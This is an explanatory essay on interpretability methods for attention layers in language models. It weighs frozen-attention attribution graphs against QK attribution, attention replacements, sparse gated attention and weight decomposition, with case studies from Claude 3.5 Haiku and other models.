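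Attention has an even larger role in FLUX.1, the image generator that *DifFRACT* (2026) studies. In the blocks that the paper covers, text and image have separate streams that interact only through attention. Freezing the attention weights makes each attention layer an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), so a feature's input can be decomposed exactly. It also gives edges from text features to image features, so the graphs can show how a word in the prompt affects part of the picture. Even with attention frozen, each graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU.

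*DifFRACT* also provides some of the better evidence that frozen-attention graphs are useful. The researchers changed the activations of features chosen from a graph while all the other layers ran as usual, and annotators labelled the images without knowing which had been altered. One experiment tried to override the model's preference for a particular colour. With the same intervention budget, changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The graph was built with fixed attention, but the features it identified were still useful when the model's attention could respond.

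The search behind the case studies was exploratory. The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test. They didn't select graphs by whether the intervention later worked, which makes the result more credible, but the result doesn't show how a graph of a randomly chosen feature would do.

### Whether the work divides so neatly

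Freezing attention first does no harm if someone later explains the attention patterns, or if researchers can tell beforehand which prompts don't need that second step. The record on the first condition is mixed. Elhage and colleagues did both steps for a two-layer model, and Ge and colleagues did both for a few behaviours in GPT-2 Small. Dunefsky and colleagues left the second step to future work. Ameisen and colleagues mostly did the same, and called attention one of the most important directions for further research. Kamath and colleagues took it up later in 2025.

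The second condition is harder to meet. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on case studies where attention wasn't central, and that in many other cases, including induction and multiple-choice questions, frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". They could judge this because they understood the tasks fairly well. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would need another way to tell whether the graph leaves out something important, and the usual quality measures don't provide one. The replacement and completeness scores compare the influence of features with the influence of error nodes, and an unexplained attention pattern counts as neither. If the toy head's graph had no error nodes, it would get a perfect completeness score even though it omits the query feature.

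Defenders of freezing can reply that researchers don't need to identify these prompts in advance, because the graph often makes the problem obvious. For example, an edge may run directly from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output, with nothing to explain why the model chose that word. The researcher then knows which position to investigate and can look for the heads responsible. Starting with frozen attention therefore leaves only a few attention scores to explain, which is far more manageable than explaining every score in the model. Ge and colleagues proceeded this way.

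I find this convincing for graphs that look empty, but less so for graphs that look complete.

The Michael Jordan graph gives a plausible account of how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, but it wouldn't show whether a feature also mattered by redirecting attention. Researchers chose the published examples partly because attention seemed unimportant in them, so those examples can't show how often this happens. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is central on a wide variety of prompts. Freezing attention is a sensible way to organize the research, but anyone who relies on a particular graph needs separate evidence that attention wasn't central to that answer.

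## The view that freezing removes the step to be explained

The objection to freezing attention is that it can remove the step the graph ought to explain. Questions about a model's answer are often about why it chose one item in the prompt over the others. If the model chooses by attending to the item's position, the recorded attention pattern already contains the choice, so the graph doesn't explain it.

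The researchers who developed the method make this criticism themselves. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. Kamath and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the first paper, write that frozen attention often kept them from understanding the crux of how a model performs a task. Outside Anthropic, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) state in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

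Both sides therefore agree about what the graphs leave out, but they can still disagree about how much it matters. The main evidence on this question comes from four behaviours that Kamath and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each behaviour, they used head loadings (each head's share of a graph edge) to find the important heads, and QK attribution (the breakdown of attention scores into pairs of features) to see why those heads attended where they did. They then tested the result by steering the model, which means scaling a feature's activation up or down and seeing how the output changes.

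### Repeating a name

Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the frozen graph from Ameisen and colleagues, edges run directly from features for the word "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph traces the output to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model repeated that word rather than "visiting" or "sad".

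The textbook explanation is induction, in which the second "Aunt" matches the word just before "Sally", so the model attends to "Sally" and copies it. The 2021 work on two-layer models had already explained this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a kind of step backward.

Kamath and colleagues found a mechanism close to textbook induction, except that it matches a category as well as a particular word. First, some heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", so the model represents "Sally" as the name of an aunt. These heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because query-side features for first names match key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Later, at the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to "Sally". Their QK circuits appear to combine two rules of thumb, one for attending to any name and one for attending to the name of an aunt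 or uncle in particular.

To test this, the researchers chose heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all the heads in the model. They suspect they needed so many because other heads compensate. They scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the experiment changed only how the heads computed their attention to "Sally", and their OV circuits could still copy everything about it.

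A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that a head can have several such reasons at once. Here Haiku has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matches a feature for "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and aunt-or-uncle features match each other separately. Leaving out smaller terms, the attention score is roughly

$$s \approx \alpha\, m_q m_k + \beta\, u_q u_k$$

where $m_q$ and $m_k$ are the activations of the two "Mary" features, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are those of the aunt-or-uncle features, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two matches. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms such as $m_q u_k$, so neither match depends on the other. They call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, since other terms also contribute, including a general bias towards names.

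*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head whose matching is looser still. It attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". A query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break just as it would in literal induction, so Luger and colleagues attribute the looseness entirely to the QK circuit. A frozen graph would show an edge from one line break to the next whether the head had matched a rhyme or a repeated word.

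### Choosing a letter

The second behaviour is answering a multiple-choice question. When the prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". In the graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the answer comes from a feature for text that follows "(b)", which is active on the correct option. The letter "B" also has a direct path to the answer. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

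Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, describe multiple-choice answering as having two stages. The model first picks an option by its content, then binds that option to its letter. On their account, the frozen graph shows where the letter came from but does not show the decision.

Ameisen and colleagues learned more by investigating manually. They found that freezing the attention patterns fixed the answer, so they concluded that attention controlled it. They also found three "correct answer" features, which seemed to mark an option as correct. Activating these on option C made the model answer "C". They guessed that a "need answer" feature at the end of the prompt matched the "correct answer" features, so that heads attended to the right option and copied its letter. But they didn't know whether the "correct answer" features affected attention, or whether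 a "need answer" feature existed. The model might instead have tagged "B" and "1945" with a shared label and used it to attend directly to the letter.

Four months later, Kamath and colleagues confirmed much of this guess. A fairly small group of heads carried the edges, and "correct answer" features on the key side raised those heads' attention scores. On the query side, part of the match came from a constant bias term, so the heads always tend to attend to correct answers. The rest came from features that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthen this tendency.

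They tested the mechanism by steering the "correct answer" features on the key side. In one experiment they suppressed the features on the text of option B, and in two others they also injected them into option A or option C. The model's answer changed as they steered, and they consider the mechanism validated. Together with the earlier result for option C, these experiments are good evidence that the features determine which option Haiku picks on this question.

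Later work found the same mechanism beyond the one question about the war. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked at 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. The same kind of head attended more to the correct option. At one such head, "correct answer" features matched "need answer" features far more strongly than 1,000 random pairs of features matched on average.

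A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that the mechanism can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. When the options come before the question, the model can't identify the correct one while processing them, because no position can use information from later in the text. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, got 91.8% of easy science questions right in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. Across three combinations of model and question type, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders. The post concludes that these models mainly use something other than a "correct answer" feature.

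The post tested only Llama 3 models, and a list of heads doesn't show which features the heads match. As the post acknowledges, two mechanisms could share the same heads. Luger and colleagues offer some support for that possibility. They studied one of the Haiku heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. The head seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with features for being about to produce that content. They saw this in sentiment classification and in dialogue, with different features each time. A head this general could plausibly handle both orders of question, but nobody has shown that it does. QK attribution has explained why Haiku attended to 1945 on this prompt, but not how models answer multiple-choice questions in general.

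### Turning small into large

Kamath and colleagues also returned to a French prompt, *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which asks for the opposite of "small". Haiku answers "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, so one or more heads presumably reversed the meaning. The researchers had suspected that "opposite heads" did this, but the graph couldn't show which heads these were or how they came to act on this prompt.

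Head loadings were concentrated in a limited set of heads. When the researchers suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. So the request for an opposite changed the answer partly by changing where the heads attended, and the frozen graph has no edge for that influence.

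### A yellow banana and a red one

In the first three cases, the graph visibly left something out, and researchers already had a reasonable guess about what it was. The fourth case is more worrying because its graph looks like an explanation.

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues traced each answer back through its graph. On the yellow prompt, "Yes" came from a "correct answer" feature, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. On the red prompt, "No" came from a feature for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Each of these features was active on only one of the two prompts.

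One step further back in the graphs, both the "plausible properties" feature and the "discordant statements" feature received strong inputs from features on the word "banana", including some for bananas and some for nouns in general. The exact set differed slightly between the prompts, but the differences did not explain why similar inputs led to opposite judgements.

Different heads carried the edges on the two prompts. What the researchers call concordance heads carried them on the yellow prompt, and discordance heads carried them on the red one. In both sets, colour features on the query side interacted with banana features on the key side. Banana and yellow together raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while banana and red did the reverse.

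A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this does to the graphs. Suppose a banana feature has an activation of 2 on both prompts. There is one head of each kind, and each connects the banana feature to its own target with a virtual weight of 1.5:

| Prompt | Concordance head's attention to "banana" | Discordance head's attention to "banana" | Input to "plausible properties" | Input to "discordant statements" |
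|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 2 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.7 |

If each target needs an input of at least 1 to become active, the yellow graph contains only "plausible properties" and the red graph contains only "discordant statements". A reader of the yellow graph sees a path from "banana" to "plausible properties" to "Yes". The banana feature is just as active on the red prompt, so the reader would naturally, but wrongly, predict "Yes" there too. Someone trying to predict the yellow answer from the red graph would do no better. The colour determines which target becomes active through the QK circuits, and neither graph has edges for those circuits.

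Of the four cases, the banana case supports the objection most strongly. The prompts differ by one word, and their graphs have similar features at the point where the explanation should begin. The difference between "Yes" and "No" lies in the attention patterns, which the graphs take as given. On the previous view, researchers can postpone the question about attention until a graph shows that they need to ask it, but someone who had only the graph for the "yellow" prompt would have little reason to ask.

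The intervention supports this account. On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one only on the query side of the two sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate steering strengths. In further experiments, scaling the output of a single head of either kind flipped the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

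Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if every check succeeds. The steering results alone don't establish this.

The same heads appear to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when 6 replaces the 5. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacts with features for the second number in the sum. When that number is 5, the interaction raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores. When it is 6, the signs reverse. The model seems to check a property that a correct sum would have. The researchers saw no clear evidence that it first works out the sum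 and then compares it with 23.

There is also evidence in the heads' weights. Write $W_{QK}$ for the product $W_Q^T W_K$ in the attention score. If $v$ is one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and both positions contain $v$, the direct contribution to the score is

$$v^T W_{QK}\, v = \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Information that the two positions share therefore tends to raise a concordance head's score and lower a discordance head's. This fits the idea that these heads detect agreement and disagreement, but it doesn't show which properties they can compare.

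Explaining the attention on the yellow prompt wouldn't have been enough to predict the model's answer to the red one. Head loadings for the yellow graph identify the concordance heads, because those heads carried its edges. A researcher could fully explain their attention scores and still not know that another set of heads would produce a "No". Kamath and colleagues identified both sets by comparing the two prompts. They needed QK attribution to explain the attention, and a second prompt to find out what the model would do when the colour was wrong.

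### What the QK analysis left open

Even in these favourable cases, the explanations are incomplete. On the war question, Haiku attends to 1945 because it has already marked that option as correct. The QK analysis therefore explained the choice of letter, but not much of the factual recall behind it. Kamath and colleagues found signs that the "correct answer" features combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the end of World War II in the question. They couldn't trace the mechanism further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

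The induction analysis leaves out position. If a story mentioned several people with titles, the model should presumably prefer the most recent one, but the feature pairs found for "Aunt Sally" don't explain how it would. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text. As Kamath and colleagues note, this positional information affects attention scores without being in the residual stream, so a breakdown into residual-stream features alone will miss it.

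Competition between positions is another gap. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to an aunt's name if there is one, and otherwise to any name" by giving aunts' names higher scores. Luger and colleagues point out that they have studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they would have missed such a rule. Kamath and colleagues say they still need to find out which properties the banana heads can check and exactly what the OV circuits use to produce the judgement.

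### Prompts chosen because attention matters

Defenders of freezing can reply that these prompts are weak evidence about ordinary ones, because researchers chose them to show where attention matters. Three of the four behaviours came from earlier work in which the graphs had already failed to explain them, and a set of known failures can't show how often the method fails.

Another possible reply is that a graph doesn't have to be a complete explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, treat graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test by perturbing the model. This worked fairly well for the name, the letter and the antonym, where the guesses were roughly right, but less well for the banana. Kamath and colleagues first supposed that the model recalls a banana's colour and compares it with the colour in the question, and they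 found no clear evidence for that. The frozen graphs gave them no reason to suspect that two sets of heads were competing.

How much weight either reply deserves depends on how common such prompts are, which nobody appears to have measured. Ameisen and colleagues suspect there are many but give no count. Luger and colleagues found induction heads in all layers of Haiku, which suggests that attention-based copying isn't rare, but they counted heads, not the answers that depend on them. A direct estimate would need a random sample of prompts and a test of whether freezing attention locks in the answer, as it did for the question about the war.

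## The view that query-key computation can be added back

Freezing attention leaves the query-key computation out of the explanation, but several groups of researchers think they can add it back. Some break down the recorded attention scores, and some replace the attention layers with units that are easier to interpret. Others retrain the model or decompose its weights. It matters whether each proposal explains why the attention pattern formed, and how much the proposal still depends on a single prompt.

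### Expanding the attention score

The most direct repair is QK attribution, from Kamath and colleagues. It works because the attention score is bilinear, which means that the score is linear in the stream at either position as long as the other position stays fixed. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at position *i* as a sum:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m^{(i)} f_m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature *m*, $a_m^{(i)}$ is its activation at position *i*, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, the part of the stream that the features miss. Substituting this sum for both positions gives

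$$s_{ij} = \Big(\sum_m a_m^{(i)} f_m + b + \varepsilon_i\Big)^T W_{QK}\Big(\sum_n a_n^{(j)} f_n + b + \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

Multiplying out the brackets produces a long list of terms that add up exactly to the score. Most of them pair one query-side feature with one key-side feature:

$$a_m^{(i)}\,a_n^{(j)}\,\big(f_m^T W_{QK} f_n\big)$$

The remaining terms have the bias or an error on at least one side. The researchers sort the list by size and read the labels of the features in the largest terms.

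On its first prompt, the toy head from earlier sections has only one such term, 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, where 0.5 is the part in brackets and the two activations come from the run. If the model normalizes the stream before computing queries and keys, researchers also have to adjust the feature directions with the denominators from that run. The terms always add up to the attention score, even when the largest ones involve errors, so a complete list can still be a poor explanation.

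### What competition does to the pattern

QK attribution explains the scores, but not the pattern that the softmax makes from them. The toy head shows how far the two can come apart:

| | Terms in the source's score | Rival's score | Attention weight on source | Input to target from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Rival's score raised | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
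| Both scores raised by 3 | 2 + 3 | 3 | 0.88 | 2.64 |

In the second row, a feature at the rival position now matches the query. The target loses 43% of its input from the source, although the source's list of terms is unchanged. In the third row, the largest term in the list is now the 3, but it has no effect on the pattern because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A query feature paired with the key-side bias could produce a term like this because the bias is the same vector at every position, although normalization and positional rotation would make the term vary somewhat in a real model.

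The softmax formula suggests a partial remedy. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$$

A researcher can therefore subtract one position's list of terms from another's, which cancels whatever they share. For the toy head, the difference is 2 in the first and third rows and 0 in the second, which matches the weights. The difference explains why a head attended more to one position than to another. But to explain the whole pattern, the researcher has to know which competing positions to compare, and there can be up to 999 of them for the last position in a prompt of 1,000 text tokens. Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms at every position, including negative ones, but look for the important competing positions by hand.

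### Connecting scores to edges

An explained attention score is useful only if the researcher knows what the head did with its attention, which is why Kamath and colleagues also calculate head loadings. For a source feature at position *j* and a target feature at position *i*, one layer later, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s a_t \big(v_t^T W_O^h W_V^h v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

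where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two features' directions. Each term in the sum is one head's loading. A researcher who wants to understand an edge finds the heads with the largest loadings and then runs QK attribution on those heads at the same two positions.

The last factor, $A^h_{ij}$, is the attention weight recorded on the prompt. If two heads have identical OV circuits, but one gives the source a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the first has nine times the loading. Head loadings therefore select heads by what they attended to on this prompt. A head that attended elsewhere gets a loading near zero even if it would determine the answer on a slightly different prompt, as the discordance heads did when the banana was red.

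The formula covers only one layer because the researchers place features at every layer. They call this checkpointing, and they do it to avoid an exponential number of routes. Several heads can still share an edge, but a chain of heads becomes a path of several edges.

They tried three ways to do this. One was to replace each attention layer with multi-token transcoders, which the next part of this section describes. Another was to train sparse autoencoders on the attention layers' outputs and add those features to a graph that already had transcoder features. With both methods, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. The third method, which they adopted, was to train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer.

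The third option loses the linearity that transcoders provide, because it computes edges through an MLP from the gradient of the real MLP, which depends on which neurons are active. A ReLU neuron, for example, passes on small changes when its input is 1 and blocks them when its input is −1. The same two features could therefore have an edge on one prompt and none on another, even if attention doesn't change.

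Using an autoencoder instead of a transcoder also changes what the graph describes. A transcoder's encoder is part of a replacement model that a researcher can run, but Kamath and colleagues regard the autoencoder's encoder only as a tool for inferring which features are active.

### Replacing the attention layer

A transcoder can replace an MLP, so perhaps something similar can replace an attention layer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts, and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. They began with the most ambitious attempt, training a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a real one. This layer would have computed its own attention patterns, and some of its heads were interpretable. But the results were messy, and the researchers turned to simpler experiments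 after running into training problems they couldn't solve.

One of these was the multi-token transcoder. Each of its features becomes active at a source position, much like a feature in a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder then moves the activation to later positions with a weighted mix of the real heads' attention patterns, and finally adds the feature's output direction at the destination. Leaving out biases, the output at position *i* is

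$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\lambda_{f0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h \lambda_{fh}\,A^h_{ij}\Big)\, z_{fj}$$

where $z_{fj}$ is the activation of feature *f* at position *j*, $d_f$ is its output direction, and $\lambda_{fh}$ is the weight it gives to head *h*. The symbol $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise, so $\lambda_{f0}$ lets a feature stay where it is. Training fixes every $\lambda$, and the same values apply to all prompts.

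Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Others perform induction, relying mainly on known induction heads. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This is moderate evidence that the model spreads single behaviours across several heads, which would be a problem for QK attribution because it explains heads one at a time.

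But the patterns $A^h_{ij}$ in the formula still come from the original model, and Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders can't show how these patterns form. A multi-token transcoder provides units that are the same on every prompt but doesn't explain why any head attended where it did, so its strengths are roughly the opposite of QK attribution's.

They modeled the attention patterns separately, using a method they call QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's queries into features, and another does the same for its keys. Each query feature can interact only with the key feature that shares its index. The method sums the resulting scores, applies the softmax, and trains the features to reproduce the real pattern. Unlike QK attribution, this includes competition between positions from the start.

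In early experiments, the researchers struggled to match the real attention patterns with the simplest features unless many were active. In almost every variant, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more didn't help. Many of these features were interpretable, including one for induction on surnames. The researchers suspected that a reasonable number of simple feature pairs might not be enough to reproduce a pattern, and moved on to more complex ones.

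Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) also replaces the attention layer, but it computes its own attention patterns. Luger and colleagues explain that Lorsa learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of features, whereas multi-token transcoders mix the original heads' patterns. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combines Lorsa with transcoders for the MLPs to form what it calls a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The graphs have separate nodes for attention, and selecting one opens a panel that lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

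This goes further than the other replacements, since Lorsa's QK circuits are the same for every prompt and can respond when the input changes. It is still unclear whether they compute attention from the same features as the original heads. Suppose the toy head's query feature almost always appears in training text with a second feature. A replacement could learn to use the second feature instead, and its patterns would look right until a prompt contained only one of the two. A test would have to compare the replacement with the original on such prompts, or after the same intervention. Neuronpedia's page explains how to read the graphs but gives no measure of how closely the replacement follows Qwen.

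Luger and colleagues object that in all these methods, each feature writes in only one output direction, so a single behaviour such as copying can end up split across many features. Lorsa's QK circuits can also be as complex as an ordinary attention head's, so someone still has to interpret them.

### Retraining the model to attend less

Researchers can also change the model so that it has less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a random gate for each pair of positions in each head. With $G_{ij}$ equal to 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, the head's output becomes

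$$h_i = \sum_{j\le i} G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j$$

The gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ is the query at position *i*, $k_j$ is the key at position *j*, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's prediction loss. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above.

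The researchers applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They set the loss limits at 3.50 for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, which started at 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. Going from the starting loss to the limit raises perplexity, a standard measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. On average, only 0.22% of the gates in GPT-2 and 0.44% of those in OLMo stayed open. For GPT-2, which was run on 64-token texts, this means fewer than ten open gates per head. The increase in loss is small for such a large reduction in open gates, but the paper's claim that the method sacrifices no performance is slightly too strong.

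The gates also remove part of the competition problem. Whether a gate opens depends only on the query and key for its own pair of positions, so a rival position can't close it. But the softmax still determines how much passes through an open gate. If the toy head had gates, raising the rival's score wouldn't change how likely the source's gate is to be open, but the source's attention weight would still fall from 0.88 to 0.50.

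The benefit is clearest for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which both the original and the sparse GPT-2 complete with "small". In the sparse model, five heads account for 80% of the connection between the features for "large" and the output, compared with more than forty in the original model. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the final position. With so few heads, the researchers could trace the heads' queries and keys back to features. The queries depended mainly on features for text in quotation marks or brackets, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large". Calculating the heads' contributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours.

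This agrees only partly with the antonym case in Haiku, though the paper treats the two as agreeing. The "opposite" features acted on the query side in Haiku and on the key side here, so the two models may use different mechanisms for what looks like the same task.

An explanation of the sparse model is weak evidence about the original GPT-2. For two standard tasks, the researchers compared the most important heads in the two models, and only 40–50% were the same. For individual pairs of positions, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% when they matched heads at random. They say they want to reorganize the computation instead of preserving it, which is fine if people then use the sparse model. The graphs still freeze attention and use quantities from one prompt, so even though sparsity makes the patterns easier to explain, someone has to explain them again for each prompt.

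### Testing a head on many prompts

Explaining a head one prompt at a time can suggest a wrong rule. Luger and colleagues found a clear example with HeadVis, their tool for viewing an attention head's behaviour across a large set of texts. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". One early head attends from the second token back to the first. QK attribution on individual examples pointed to a match between a feature for the particular three digits and a feature for "1", which would suggest that the head does this for every year in the range.

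The researchers then tried different years in a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated a cutoff. Luger and colleagues conclude that attributions for single examples don't "give a rule that predicts the circuit on arbitrary inputs". The attributions may well have been correct for each year the researchers examined, but they did not cover the years where the match failed.

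The rule for another head has been better tested. This head attends from the name of a group to something outside that group, such as from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, when one of the five is in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

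They found a reason in the head's queries and keys. After subtracting the averages, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign of the similarity.

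Competition between the cities also matters, because the foreign city seems to get the most attention through the head suppressing the other four, with no special match between the country and the foreign city. Running QK attribution only on the pair with high attention might show little of interest, since the relevant terms are the negative ones at the other four cities.

The rule was harder to recognize on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written Zambian features. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. These results fit the rule, since attention is suppressed for the country that belongs, but the rule leaves much of the variation between the others unexplained. Luger and colleagues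 think the rule describes only part of what the head does with places.

The trained weights can also suggest how an explanation might extend to unexamined prompts. For the head that chooses multiple-choice answers, the researchers looked for features that the head's key matrix maps close to the "correct answer" feature. They found other features for relevant content, although these were almost unrelated in the residual stream. The head should therefore treat them similarly wherever they appear. However, the researchers checked only a handful of examples, and they aren't fully convinced that the head has a single function.

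### Finding shared directions in queries and keys

Lee and colleagues begin with many prompts instead of one. They choose a property that might explain a head's attention and collect pairs of queries and keys, some of which match on that property and some of which don't. They then average the products of the queries and keys in each group and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

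If everything else is equal between the groups, the difference contains only the interactions that depend on the property. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, then gives the directions in query space and key space that represent the property.

In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 2,000 prompts, each with a list of items and a question about one category, such as fruits. Certain heads attend to the items in the requested category. Each of the five categories used one direction. When the researchers swapped the category components of the keys between an item in the requested category and an item in another, much of the attention moved to the second item. Some of it stayed, so the heads must also use something else.

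The other experiment used 3,000 prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and then asked which box holds a particular object, such as the jam. The model could find the box by the object's place in the order or its identity. Order took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Changing the order and identity components together moved most of the attention to another box, while changing random components of the same size did almost nothing. The order directions also worked for objects that the researchers hadn't used to find them, which suggests they aren't specific to particular words.

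Lee and colleagues can use these directions, which come from thousands of prompts, to divide any attention score from a single prompt into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. They also intervene on components and measure the attention after the softmax, which tests whether a component can shift the pattern.

A more basic limitation of the method is that someone has to guess the relevant property first. It would not have found the cutoff at 1986 unless a researcher had thought to compare earlier and later years. It can also fail to separate two properties if the head represents them in too few dimensions, as Lee and colleagues showed in a toy model. The directions hold for the kind of prompt that produced them, which may be much narrower than the range of text the head processes.

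### Taking the weights apart

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose the weights themselves. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They train the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few on any text, and removing the rest barely changes its output. An adversarial procedure searches for the combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal changes the output most, so a convenient but false decomposition is less likely to pass. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

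If $U_c V_c^T$ is a query subcomponent and $U_{c'} V_{c'}^T$ a key subcomponent, the full QK circuit becomes a sum over pairs:

$$W_Q^T R_\tau W_K = \sum_{c,c'} V_c\,\big(U_c^T R_\tau U_{c'}\big)\,V_{c'}^T$$

Here $R_\tau$ is the positional rotation for two positions a distance $\tau$ apart, which Kamath and colleagues leave out. The bracketed part, after some rescaling, measures how strongly two subcomponents interact at each distance. It comes almost entirely from the weights, although the researchers also use training text to find the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation. To explain a score on a particular prompt, they multiply each pair's interaction by the pair's activations on that prompt, and the products add up to the score.

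The second attention layer has 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, which form only 720 pairs. One pair is active almost everywhere and interacts strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent text tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. This is good evidence that the model spreads the behaviour across heads, which head-by-head analysis could easily have missed.

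Another pair detects the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is" or "seems". The query subcomponent responds to the verb, and the key subcomponent responds to "it". The pair often raises the score even when the verb and "it" are far apart and unrelated. The researchers noticed this by looking at many texts, and a single example of "it is" would not have revealed it.

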